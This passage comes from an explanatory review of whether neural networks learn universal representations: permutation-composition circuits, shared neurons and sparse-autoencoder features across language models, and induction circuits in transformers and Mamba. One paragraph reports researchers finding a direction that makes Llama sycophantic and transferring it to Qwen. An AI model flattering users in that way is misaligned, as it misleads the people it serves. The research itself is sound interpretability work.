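If c is correct, a⁻¹cb⁻¹ leaves everything in place and the first bracket is u · v. This is largest when u = v, but those pairs contribute nothing because u − v is zero. The five vectors are evenly spaced and taken to have length 1, so u · v = −¼ for every pair of different vectors, and the minus sign in front makes this a small positive contribution. If c is wrong, the matrix moves some vector v onto a different vector u. The bracket for that pair is 1 instead of −¼, which lowers the score if the pair's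 neuron is active.

This accounts for the multiplication that Chughtai and colleagues had not explained. The score depends on a, b and c only through a⁻¹cb⁻¹, so a network that follows the formula exactly and gets one pair of inputs right must get all 14,400 right.

Wu and colleagues used this to test the explanation. They wrote a program that takes a trained network and an explanation of it and returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy:

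1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Work out by how much its correct answer beats the runner-up, which takes only one pair of inputs.
3. For every pair, calculate an upper limit on how far the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the pairs for which the lead in step 2 is larger than the limit in step 3. The real network must be right about all of these.

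The guarantee holds even if the explanation is wrong, because a bad explanation makes the limit in step 3 large and the guaranteed accuracy low. Running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy without any explanation, so an explanation is useful here only if it gives a good guarantee in less time.

Wu and colleagues applied the test to 100 networks trained on permutations of five objects. For 45% of the networks, the program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%. The program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input. A similar program based on cosets could not guarantee an accuracy above 0% for any network, and they could not get a useful guarantee from the matrix-multiplication account either.

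A guarantee of 0% does not refute the coset explanation, because that explanation leaves many details open, such as the exact output weights, and the program had to use the worst case for each. Wu and colleagues admit that some of their assumptions may have been harsher than necessary. But they also showed that the earlier evidence for cosets was weaker than it looked. When they repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not have been using the coset method, the results went in the same direction.

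The new explanation also failed for about half of the networks. In some, the direction d differed from neuron to neuron, and in others, some pairs of vectors had no neuron. Among the 55 networks with neither fault, the average guarantee was 91.7%. Networks in which d varied tended to have larger weights and higher loss, which suggests their training had got stuck at a poor solution. Wu and colleagues do not claim to understand these networks fully.

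### Is the choice of representation arbitrary?

Wu and colleagues offer an explanation for the biggest puzzle in the 2023 results, which is why networks learned some representations more often than others. The smallest set of vectors for the standard representation has five members, so a complete circuit needs 5² = 25 neurons. For the standard representation multiplied by the sign, the smallest set has ten members, so the circuit needs 10² = 100 neurons, most of a 128-neuron layer. Ordering all the representations by the size of their smallest set matches the order of how often networks learned them, but ordering them by dimension does not.

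This explanation came after the results and covers only six representations of one group. Nobody seems to have tested it, such as by checking whether wider networks more often learn the representations that need larger circuits. If it is right, "arbitrary" is too strong a word for what varies. Different seeds still lead to different representations, so strong universality still fails for these networks, but some outcomes are much more likely than others, and circuit size helps predict which.

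The case for weak universality has become more complicated. The finding that every network used one algorithm depended on a description that left out how the neurons multiply. The finding holds at that level of detail, since each neuron in the networks that Wu and colleagues examined belonged to one representation. When the description includes the multiplication, about half of the networks demonstrably share a circuit, and the rest could have damaged versions of it or something else.

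### Why would training favour these solutions?

A network could in principle combine permutations without using representations at all, so something must steer training towards them. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, argue that it is a preference for large margins. The margin is the gap between the score of the correct answer and the highest score of any wrong one, for the pair of inputs where that gap is smallest:

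margin = min over all pairs (a, b) of [score of ab − highest score of any other c].

Larger weights would increase the margin without improving the method, so the comparison is limited to networks whose weights have the same total size. Earlier work had shown that if training includes a tiny penalty on large weights, the best possible network under that penalty comes close to having the maximum margin.

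In any maximum-margin network for permutations of five objects, each neuron provably belongs to a single representation. This matches what researchers had found in trained networks. One example network for modular addition answers everything correctly without such specialised neurons, but it has a smaller margin.

The theorem also implies that a maximum-margin network must contain every representation except the trivial one, but most of the networks trained by Chughtai and colleagues contained only two. If the theorem described those networks, they would all have learned the same representations, as strong universality requires.

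The mismatch probably comes from the theorem's assumptions. The theorem assumes a network with one hidden layer whose neurons square their inputs, an unusual measure of weight size, and training on every pair of inputs. It also requires the number of neurons to be at least twice the sum of the cubes of the representations' dimensions. For permutations of five objects, that is 2 × (1³ + 4³ + 4³ + 5³ + 5³ + 6³) = 1,190 neurons, over nine times as many as the 128 in the network that Chughtai and colleagues analyzed. When Morwani and colleagues trained networks that met the other assumptions, the margin approached the predicted maximum and each neuron settled on a single representation. For some other groups, even a maximum-margin network contains only some of the representations.

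A maximum-margin theorem describes where training should end up, but not how it gets there. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyzed the training process for any finite group and proved that each neuron almost certainly converges to a single representation (or, for representations that use complex numbers, to one together with its mirror image). Which representation it converges to depends on the neuron's random starting weights.

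In their experiments, larger representations won more often, partly because they start with an advantage. Of the 120 numbers that describe a neuron's weights for one input, 36 belong to the six-dimensional representation and only one to the sign, so a random start usually puts far more weight on the larger one. The 2023 results showed the reverse pattern, with the sign among the most common representations and the six-dimensional one never appearing. If 128 neurons each settled on a representation independently in this way, nearly every network would also contain all the larger representations. The proof again assumes that neurons square their inputs and that the network trains on every pair, and it describes a stage when the network's scores are still small. It also leaves out the penalty on large weights, which may remove most of the representations in ordinary training.

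Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, reach a third conclusion by assuming that the weights start out almost at zero. Networks then learn one representation at a time, in a fixed order. With the usual way of encoding the inputs, and representations that need no complex numbers, the one with the highest value of

1 / d^((k − 1)/2)

comes next, where d is its dimension and k is the number of elements to combine. Smaller representations therefore come first. For two permutations, the value is 0.50 for a four-dimensional representation and 0.41 for a six-dimensional one, so the preference is slight. For five permutations, the values are 0.063 and 0.028.

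Marchetti and colleagues describe this as a form of strong universality, and suggest that Chughtai and colleagues missed the order because they combined only two elements at a time. That may explain part of the disagreement. But the proof assumes that no two representations have the same value, and the standard representation and its product with the sign representation do. The formula therefore cannot explain why networks strongly preferred one of these to the other, but the number of neurons can.

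In all the theorems, neurons specialise in irreducible representations, but the representations they learn differ from one theorem to another. The experiments showed roughly the same pattern, with networks repeatedly learning irreducible representations but not always the same ones. The group's structure determines which representations are available, and details such as the network's width, its starting weights and the penalty on large weights affect which of them it learns.

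A more general theorem applies to tasks where the answer should stay the same when a symmetry acts on the input, such as recognising an object however someone rotates the picture. In *Harmonics of Learning*, Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues (2023) proved that if a network of a certain kind has this property for a finite group of symmetries, each unit's weights must match an irreducible representation of the group, up to a linear transformation. For a group of rotations or shifts, these representations are waves. Marchetti and colleagues offer the theorem as a mathematical basis for the universality hypothesis, and as a reason why wave-like features are so common in both artificial networks and brains.

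The theorem applies to any network that has the symmetry, regardless of how it was trained, but it requires strong assumptions about the network. The weights must be complex numbers, and two settings of the weights that compute the same function may differ only by a kind of rotation within each unit. To guarantee that every representation appears, the weights of different units must also be at right angles to one another. The theorem does not directly explain the striped edge detectors in image networks, because the waves in the theorem extend across the whole input, while the stripes in those detectors fade towards the border.

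## Do language models share neurons and features?

Researchers compare language models by running two trained models on the same text and looking for parts that respond alike, because they cannot analyse language models as completely as the small networks that combine permutations. The simplest parts to compare are single neurons.

### Comparing every neuron with every other

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for shared neurons in five copies of GPT-2, a design that OpenAI released in 2019. Other researchers had trained the copies from different seeds. Since only the seeds differed, Gurnee and colleagues expected the result to be a rough upper limit on how many neurons less similar models would share.

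They ran 100 million tokens of text through the models and correlated the activations of every neuron in one model with those of every neuron in the other four. With so many candidates, even an unremarkable neuron will have a fairly good best match. To correct for this, they also looked for matches among random mixtures of the neurons in each layer. A neuron's score was its

excess correlation = average over the other models of (best correlation with a neuron − best correlation with a random mixture).

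They called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5, though they acknowledged that no principled threshold exists. In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) met this threshold. The share was similar in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, but about 4.2% in the small GPT-2. A neuron with a good match in one model usually had good matches in all the others, so the matches were not just chance similarities between particular pairs of models.

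Most of the universal neurons were easy to interpret, and Gurnee and colleagues sorted them into families:

- Unigram neurons respond to one word or part of a word. Some of these respond to a single letter and, more weakly, to tokens that start with it. There were universal neurons of this kind for 18 of the 26 letters.
- Previous-token neurons respond to what came just before, such as a comma.
- Position neurons respond to how far into the text a token is.
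- Syntax neurons respond to grammatical features such as plurals and negation.
- Semantic neurons respond to topics, such as medicine or places in Canada.

The study also found similarities that do not depend on matching neurons one to one. In all five medium-sized models, neurons that raise the probability of a particular set of tokens, such as years, became increasingly common from about halfway through the network. Near the end, the balance shifted suddenly towards neurons that lower the probability of such a set. Five Pythia models with between 410 million and 6.9 billion parameters showed largely the same pattern. In Trott's terms, whole populations of neurons correspond in function and position, though most of the individual neurons have no counterpart.

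### What a missing match means

As with image networks, a neuron can lack a match even if both models contain exactly the same information. The share of unmatched neurons therefore doesn't show that about 98% of what these models learn depends on the seed.

Suppose that a text can have two properties, f₁ and f₂, which vary independently and by the same amount. Model A has one neuron for each. Model B has two neurons that mix them:

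b₁ = (f₁ + f₂)/√2 and b₂ = (f₁ − f₂)/√2.

If we plot f₁ and f₂ as the axes of a graph, B's neurons are the same axes rotated by 45 degrees. The correlation between f₁ and b₁ is 1/√2, or about 0.71, and no other pair has a higher one. Yet B contains the same information, since (b₁ + b₂)/√2 equals f₁ exactly. The best correlation falls as each neuron mixes more features. If each of B's neurons mixes four features equally, it is 0.5, and none of A's neurons could count as universal under the threshold above.

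Real neurons can't be rotated quite this freely, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so rotating a layer's neurons usually changes what the layer computes. There is more freedom in the residual stream, the running total that every layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. Apart from some complications with normalisation, the whole stream can be rotated without changing the model's output if the weights that read from it and write to it are adjusted to compensate. A low match rate between neurons therefore shows that the models assign features to neurons differently, but not whether the features themselves differ.

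### Looking for features instead

Sparse autoencoders are meant to remove this ambiguity. An autoencoder turns a list of activations h into a much longer list z, in which only a few entries are above zero, and then reconstructs h from z:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc) and ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Here σ is a function that sets most entries to zero. Each entry of z is a feature. Its encoder vector, a row of W_enc, determines when it is active, and its decoder vector, a column of W_dec, is the direction it adds to the reconstruction ĥ.

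The limit on active features helps with rotation. Suppose that f₁ and f₂ are usually absent and rarely occur together, and that in one text f₁ is 3 and f₂ is 0. Model A's neurons have the values 3 and 0, while B's are both 2.12. A dictionary that copied B's neurons would need two active entries to describe this text. A dictionary with an entry along the diagonal needs only that entry, so training favours the diagonal, and the entry is active exactly when f₁ is present. An autoencoder could therefore recover the same two features from both models. If both features were active most of the time, however, the two dictionaries would need similar numbers of active entries, and training would not strongly favour either.

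Researchers then have to pair the features of one model with those of the other. They cannot compare the directions of the decoder vectors directly, because the two models' vectors belong to different spaces, often with different numbers of dimensions. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) paired each feature with the one in the other model whose activations correlated most strongly with its own on the same tokens. This requires two models that divide text into tokens the same way, and the main comparisons were within model families, such as between the 2-billion-parameter and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2.

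The researchers hypothesized that the two models arrange their features in similar ways, even if the individual features differ. For example, the directions for "king" and "queen" might be close together in both models. They measured this similarity with two scores that ignore rotation, one based on the distances between features and the other on how well the two sets of directions line up after linear transformations. The real pairs scored significantly higher than randomly shuffled pairs, especially in the middle layers, and so did groups of features about one subject, such as emotions.

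This is good evidence that features with counterparts have similar neighbours in both models. It doesn't show how many features have counterparts, because Lan and colleagues removed many of the poor matches before calculating the scores. They dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, which they report raised the scores significantly. They also dropped pairs whose two features had no keyword in common among the tokens that most strongly activated them. The random baseline is also easy to beat, since shuffling destroys even a weak relation between the features.

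### The same model, two dictionaries

A more basic problem is that training the autoencoder also depends on a random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were trained on the same layer of the same Pythia model, using the same text in the same order.

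Since both dictionaries were trained on the same model, Paulo and Belrose could compare the vectors directly. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, once for the encoder vectors and once for the decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Only 42% of the 32,768 features were shared. For a dictionary of about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

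Many of the features without a close match were still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The feature it was paired with in the other dictionary responded to characters inside longer words, often not in English, and the two vectors had a similarity of only 0.10. Training more autoencoders slowly reduced the share of unmatched features. With nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in any one dictionary appeared in none of the others.

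Any comparison between models has to allow for the method's noise floor, which is the disagreement it produces when repeated on one network. If two dictionaries for the same model share 42% of their features, then 42% is about the highest match we could expect between two models by the same criterion, even if the models were identical. A missing match is weak evidence of a difference unless researchers also report how often each model's features match across different dictionaries for that model.

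Sharing a seed can also make autoencoders seem to agree more than they do. Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind researchers that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, a large public collection, started from the same seed. They suspect this is why another team found such good matches between adjacent layers of Gemma 2.

### Which features come back?

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and calculated how often each feature reappeared. They used a looser criterion that compared only the decoder vectors. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%.

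Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing unstable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features because those were active less often. Unstable features also tended to respond to superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in the automatically generated descriptions of 39% of unstable features, compared with 11% of stable ones. So the 10% of features that hardly ever reappeared had less effect on the model than one would expect from their number.

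Gerasimov and colleagues think many features are unstable because of a smaller-scale version of the rotation problem. They tested the idea with artificial data built from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in directions with no special arrangement, and the other 20 all lay in a single plane. Any point in a plane is a combination of two directions, so an autoencoder can describe the plane about equally well with many different sets of features. As expected, the autoencoders recovered the 80 almost every time and the 20 only about a quarter of the time, although they did find the plane.

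In GPT-2, the directions of unstable features from one run also accounted well for those from other runs. However, considerable overlap would be expected by chance, because these features effectively occupied about 60% of the available dimensions. Gerasimov and colleagues say the mechanism may not explain every unstable feature.

When autoencoders were trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, many of their features still got plausible descriptions, but few of the features reappeared from run to run. A convincing description is therefore poor evidence that the model learned a feature, and recurrence across runs is a better test.

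Even so, the share of stable features depends heavily on the type of autoencoder. An older type, which penalises activity instead of fixing the number of active features, had 81% stable features and almost no unstable ones (0.3%). But it explained 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for the newer type at similar sparsity. The older type would probably produce more matches than the newer one when comparing the same two models.

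Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries trained on small samples of activations from Gemma 2 with one trained on 500 million tokens. Five million tokens were enough for nearly as good a reconstruction, but only 2% of the features strictly matched those in the large-sample dictionary. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. A dictionary can therefore reconstruct a model's activations accurately even when more data would still change many of its features.

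Ghosh and colleagues also proved that dictionaries trained on different amounts of data will eventually contain the same features under certain conditions. These include that training finds the best possible dictionary and that all the best dictionaries contain the same features, apart from their order. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8%, which suggests at least one of these conditions fails in practice. If several dictionaries are equally good, no amount of data will show which one the model "really" uses.

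### One dictionary for several models

Training a single dictionary on several models at once avoids having to pair features afterwards. In a crosscoder, each model has its own encoder and decoder, but they share one list of features. The crosscoder averages the encoders' outputs, keeps the largest values and uses them to reconstruct the activations of both models. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, were the first to use the method on models with different architectures. To see whether a feature belongs to model A, model B or both, researchers compare the lengths of its two decoder vectors:

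R = ‖d_A‖ / (‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖).

A value near 0.5 means the feature contributes about equally to both reconstructions, and a value near 1 means it contributes almost only to A's.

The crosscoder is biased toward finding shared features. Its dictionary holds a limited number of features, and a feature that helps reconstruct both models' activations reduces the total error more than one that helps with a single model. The crosscoder also averages the encoders' outputs, which gives each feature a single activation value for both models, so the method cannot show that a feature was active in only one of them.

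Jiralerspong and Bricken tested how much this matters with artificial data containing 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of two simulated models. The crosscoders consistently learned these later than the shared concepts, and small dictionaries missed many of them. The researchers then built a version that reserves some features for each model and prevents them from contributing to the other. It found more of the exclusive concepts but usually produced more false positives, including shared concepts labelled as exclusive.

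So the standard design tends to hide differences between models, and the modified one can show differences that aren't real. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept these false differences because they want to find dangerous behaviour that is new in a model, and they would rather investigate a false alarm than miss something. When they used the modified design to compare Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, they found a feature in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. But researchers decide in advance how many features to reserve, so they can't use the method to measure what proportion of features two models share.

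One of their tests is evidence that the models really share features. They took a direction that makes Llama sycophantic, which had been found without the crosscoder, and used the shared features to translate it into Qwen's activations. Adding the translated direction made Qwen sycophantic in much the same way, which would be unlikely if the features had been paired arbitrarily.

Universal sparse autoencoders instead use one randomly chosen model's encoder to produce the features for each batch of data, and each model's decoder has to reconstruct that model's activations from them. This directly rewards features that work for all the models. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) used a related design on four models with one to two billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Its shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as separate dictionaries did.

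Ognev and colleagues also showed how a joint dictionary can create agreement. In SPARC, an earlier method, all the models together determine which features are active, so every model has the same active features. For each feature, Ognev and colleagues listed the 50 places in a text where it was most active in each model. With joint selection, a typical SPARC feature had 34 of the 50 places in common across models. When each model's encoder selected features alone, the typical overlap fell to zero. They attribute the drop mainly to Gemma using only about a quarter of the dictionary on its own. In their own dictionary, which they had trained to work with one model at a time, the overlap fell only from 33.5 to 31.5. For separately trained dictionaries with features matched afterwards, it was 13.5.

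The gap between 31.5 and 13.5 is hard to interpret. Separate dictionaries underestimate sharing because they are unstable. The joint dictionary may overestimate it, because its training rewards features from one model that can reconstruct another's activations. In a shorter experiment, removing this reward cut the overlap from 20 places to 10 and the typical correlation between models from 0.87 to 0.70. So at least part of the agreement came from the training objective, although much of it remained without the reward.

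Features that activate on the same text in different models do not necessarily have the same effects. Ognev and colleagues scored written descriptions of the shared features in each model. Scores for how well a description matched the text that activates a feature correlated at about 0.92 between models, but scores for whether changing the feature had the described effect correlated at only 0.37. The researchers conclude that the computation each model performs with these features is partly specific to that model.

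### Are the features the same up to rotation?

McCann's *Polymorphism Is Rotation* claims that features from different seeds match after one rotation of the residual stream. It tests this on a transformer with about 104,000 parameters that tracks nested brackets, and on nine seeds of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model.

The test begins by applying an autoencoder trained on one seed to the activations of another. This failed badly in most layers, with reconstructions worse than simply guessing the average activation every time. McCann then ran the same text through both models and found the rotation R that brings their activations as close together as possible:

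R = the rotation O that minimises ‖A₂O − A₁‖,

where each row of A₁ and A₂ holds the two models' activations for the same token. After this rotation, the first model's autoencoder explained between 85% and 99% of the variance in the second Pythia model's activations. In the bracket models it did almost as well as on the model it was trained on. The rotations themselves were statistically indistinguishable from random ones, as we would expect if nothing in training favoured a particular orientation.

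The good reconstructions are weaker evidence than they seem. McCann also gave the bracket model's autoencoder random noise with the same average and the same correlations between dimensions as the real activations. The autoencoder explained 94% to 98% of the variance in the noise, compared with 98% to 99% for the rotated activations. The noise contained no features, so a high score mostly shows that the activations have the right average and correlations.

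Another result is hard to fit with the hypothesis. When McCann trained a separate autoencoder on each Pythia seed, the decoder vectors matched across seeds without any rotation, with an average best cosine similarity above 0.9. McCann concludes that the decoders agree while the encoders work in rotated coordinates. But if the models' activations differ by a random rotation, the directions needed to reconstruct them should differ by the same rotation. The best match for a vector among about 4,000 random directions in 512 dimensions would usually have a cosine similarity below 0.2. The decoders may match because the autoencoders started from the same random weights and stayed close to them, as could happen with the shared seed in Gemma Scope. In that case, the match would be weak evidence about the models.

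Whether the hypothesis that models' features are the "same up to rotation" can be falsified depends on the test. Rotation preserves lengths and angles, so the hypothesis would be false if features that are nearly parallel in one model were at right angles in another. It would also be false if no rotation could make corresponding features active on the same text. Reconstruction is too lenient a test because noise nearly passes it.

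McCann checked whether individual features were active in the same places in both models. In Pythia, rotation raised the average correlation from almost zero to between 0.25 and 0.44, depending on the layer. Between 15% and 51% of features had a correlation above 0.5. McCann applied the same autoencoder to both models, so unstable dictionaries can't explain why the correlations weren't higher. Small errors in the rotation could contribute, though, by pushing some features above or below the point where they become active. Rotation accounts for part of the difference between seeds, but the features of these models are not simply rotated copies.

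McCann attributes the remainder to a smaller difference that is not a rotation. That may be right, but allowing more kinds of transformation makes the hypothesis harder to refute. A general linear transformation can stretch some directions and shrink others, which changes the angles between features, and a flexible enough nonlinear transformation could match almost any two models. To keep the claim testable, researchers would have to choose which transformations to allow in advance, fit them on one set of texts and check individual features on another.

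Interventions would be a stricter test. The hypothesis predicts that if a direction changes one model's behaviour, it will have the same effect in another model after rotation. McCann counts this as qualitatively confirmed because unrotated directions did not transfer properly between the Pythia models, but many other hypotheses also predict that failure. The bracket models test more directly whether the networks work the same way. McCann aligned their weights as closely as possible, allowing for rotations and reordered parts, then used the effect of removing each component from one network to predict the effect of removing its counterpart from another. The correlations were between 0.52 and 0.69, far below the 0.99 McCann had set in advance as the standard for a match.

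## Do language models share circuits?

Ognev and colleagues changed the same features in several language models and found that two models can share features but use them differently. Shared features therefore do not establish that models share circuits. The best evidence for shared circuits concerns induction, a simple method of continuing a pattern that has already appeared in the text.

### How induction works

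Suppose that a text consists of the tokens A, B, C and then A again. A transformer can predict that B comes next in three steps:

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head copies information from each token to the one after it. Position 2 now holds the information "this is B, and A came before it". Position 3 holds C and the fact that B came before it.
2. In a later layer, an induction head at the second A compares the current token with what came before each earlier token. Position 2 matches, so the head attends to it.
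3. The head copies the token at that position, B, and raises its score as the next token.

The circuit needs two layers because an attention head can only compare the information held at two positions. Without step 1, nothing at position 2 would indicate that A came before B. The method works for any A and B, including pairs the model never saw in training.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, used this last property as a test. They showed each model a random sequence of tokens twice. A head counted as an induction head if, during the repeat, it attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time and raised that token's score. This definition covers only the head's behavior and does not require a previous-token head.

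They applied the test to 34 transformers, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. Every model with more than one layer formed induction heads, and ordinary one-layer models never did. The heads appeared abruptly, mostly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training and somewhat earlier in the small models. Trott found previous-token heads emerging at about the same point in every Pythia seed.

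In the same period, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text, an ability called in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues measured this ability as the drop in prediction error from the 50th token to the 500th. The drop grew from less than 0.15 nats (a unit of prediction error) to about 0.4 nats and then stayed there, whatever the size of the model.

The models varied in size and in whether they had layers of neurons as well as attention. Some of the small models trained on a different dataset, of books only. Olsson and colleagues trained each model once, so they did not test the effect of the random seed separately. All models with the same dataset trained on the same examples in the same order, which could make their timing more alike.

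For small models, the evidence that induction heads matter is causal. When the researchers removed the induction heads from small models that had only attention layers, almost all of the in-context learning disappeared. They also changed the design so that one layer would be enough. An attention head compares the current token with a list of numbers, called a key, at each earlier position. In the modified models, the key at position j became

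s · kⱼ + (1 − s) · kⱼ₋₁,

where kⱼ is the ordinary key and each head learns its own s between 0 and 1. Part of the information about the previous token is then already in place, so the head does not need step 1. One-layer models with this change improved abruptly at in-context learning, and two-layer models improved earlier than usual.

Olsson and colleagues showed that their largest models contain induction heads. They did not remove heads from these models, so the evidence that induction heads account for most of the in-context learning there is correlational.

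They also invited outside researchers to comment, and Adam Scherlis reported that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had reliably found the circuit in two-layer models with only attention. To test the standard description of the circuit, the group replaced each head's attention with an idealised version. Exact attention to the previous token preserved 99% of the previous-token head's contribution to the model's predictions. A simple induction rule preserved only about 65% of the induction head's contribution. Allowing the rule to match two tokens in a row raised this to about 75%, so even in a very small model the description did not account for about a quarter of the head's contribution.

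In larger models, heads that pass the test can behave differently on ordinary text. One head in the 13-billion-parameter model mostly copies repeated phrases. Another helps translate between English, French and German by attending to the word in the earlier sentence that should be translated next. Both attend to the expected token when the text is random. Finding induction heads in two models therefore shows that the models share at least one behaviour, but the heads may have different roles on ordinary text.

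The wiring can differ too. Olsson and colleagues reported evidence that GPT-2 has a second way to do induction. When it reaches the second A in A B C A, an early head finds the first A and copies its position, 1. The induction head adds one and attends to position 2, where it finds B. Their own models could not do this, because their design does not add positional information to the residual stream. A fairly minor design choice can therefore determine which circuits are possible, even when the behaviour is the same.

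### Do circuits survive changes in size and further training?

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, studied less basic circuits. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and followed each one through training on 300 billion tokens. The models had four simple tasks:

- working out who receives something, as in "After Ann and Tom sat down, Ann passed the salt to", where the answer is "Tom"
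- choosing "he" or "she" to match a name
- completing a range of years with a later year than the one it starts from
- making a verb agree with its subject

For each model and checkpoint, the researchers used an automated method to estimate how much each connection mattered to the task. They then looked for the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance when they corrupted the rest.

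They examined the first task in most detail, because other researchers had already traced its circuit in GPT-2 small. In the example above, the circuit works as follows:

1. Induction heads and duplicate-token heads detect that "Ann" has appeared before.
2. Another group, called S-inhibition heads, uses this information to steer later heads away from "Ann".
3. Name-mover heads attend to "Tom" and copy it to the end of the sentence. Copy suppression heads lower the score of the repeated name.

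The heads that performed these functions changed during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Late in training, the main successor head (which helps with the years task by promoting the next item in a series) lost that function while a head in another layer gained it. The model's performance stayed much the same throughout.

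To check whether the method had also stayed the same, Tigges and colleagues calculated a ratio for each step:

share explained = (effect of removing the expected kind of head) / (effect of removing everything that could contribute to that step).

The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. They did not change dramatically when individual heads changed roles, and they were also high in the larger models. This causal evidence suggests that an algorithm can persist when the components that carry it out change. A description of the three steps would still apply later in the same training run, when a list of head numbers would be out of date.

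A share just above 50% still leaves room for a lot of variation. If the expected heads account for 60% of a step in two models, the other 40% could work differently in each, and this measure would not detect it. Some criteria were also lenient. In the first step, heads counted as the expected kind if their induction or duplicate-token score was above average. Tigges and colleagues also followed the algorithm through training for only one of the four tasks.

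They did find some differences. The 160-million-parameter model had no duplicate-token heads in its circuit, while the larger ones did. Larger models generally used more components, with several heads sharing a role that fewer heads filled in a small model. Copy suppression heads also had opposite effects in GPT-2 small and Pythia. In GPT-2 small, they lower the score of the correct name, which makes the model worse at the task, while in Pythia they lower the score of the wrong name, which helps.

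This study used one training run for each model size, so it provides little evidence about whether circuits differ between random seeds. The Pythia models also share a design and a training dataset, and Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement could be specific to this family.

### Models without attention

Comparing a transformer with a model that has no attention heads is a harder test. Mamba, an alternative design, reads text in order and keeps a running memory called a state. At each token i, it updates the state h according to

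hᵢ = F_a(cᵢ) · hᵢ₋₁ + F_b(cᵢ).

Here F_a controls how much of the old state to keep, and F_b determines what to add. Both depend on cᵢ, which a short convolution produces by mixing the current token with the three before it.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universality*, compared a 130-million-parameter Mamba with the 160-million-parameter Pythia. The two models have the same training dataset and divide text into tokens in the same way. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on every layer of both, ran a million tokens through the models, and looked for the Mamba feature that correlated most strongly with each Pythia feature. They then repeated the comparison with smaller changes:

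| What differs from the original Pythia and its autoencoders | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Only the autoencoders, retrained from a new seed | 0.806 |
| The model's seed, with new autoencoders | 0.725 |
| The architecture, with new autoencoders | 0.681 |

These comparisons provide the noise floor that many studies of features lack. The Mamba score is 0.319 below a perfect match, but retraining the autoencoders alone produces a shortfall of 0.194, about 60% as large. Changing the seed lowers the score by another 0.081, and changing the architecture as well lowers it by only 0.044 more. The average score against a random dictionary was below 0.2.

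The last step may be a little too small, because Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia, which gave each Pythia feature twice as many candidates for its best match. In the 2024 draft of the paper, Wang and colleagues also repeated the comparison with RWKV, another alternative to the transformer, and reached similar conclusions.

The best-matched features, with correlations close to 1, mostly responded to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a particular prefix, which almost any language model would need to represent. Features with more abstract themes usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Wang and colleagues suggest that two such features can share a theme but respond most strongly to different examples. They could not identify any feature specific to one architecture, because a low correlation might only mean that a feature was complex.

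Matching features tended to appear at the same relative depth, so a feature in layer 6 of Pythia's 12 usually had its best match around layer 12 of Mamba's 24. Wilam's two code models, by contrast, handled the same concepts at quite different relative depths.

All of this evidence is correlational, but Wang and colleagues used interventions to study induction in Mamba. They ran the model on a text of the form A B … A, and on a second version with a different token in place of B. They then copied parts of the model's internal state from the second run into the first and measured how much the score for B fell.

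The state in layer 17 mattered most. The important information entered it at the token after B, where the convolution had combined A and B. When the model reaches A again, it retrieves B from the state. The convolution therefore does the job of the previous-token head, and the state replaces the induction head's search through earlier tokens.

Wang and colleagues call the delay an "off-by-one" preference. Mamba could have stored the pair as soon as it reached B, because the convolution had access to both tokens. The researchers saw the same delay in an early look at the task with two names, and do not know its cause. The table compares the three ways of continuing A B C A with B.

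| Circuit | What the model stores | How it finds B |
|---|---|---|
| Usual circuit in transformers | At B, the fact that A came before | The second A matches what is stored at B |
| Alternative in GPT-2 | At the second A, the position of the first A | The head moves forward one position |
| Mamba | At C, the pair A and B | The second A retrieves B from the state |

Wang and colleagues conclude that Mamba and transformers implement the same algorithm. That is reasonable if the algorithm is described as "store each token with the one before it, then look up the current token". The circuits differ if the description also includes where the model stores the pair or which components carry out the steps. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison is qualitative, with no measure of how similar the circuits are.

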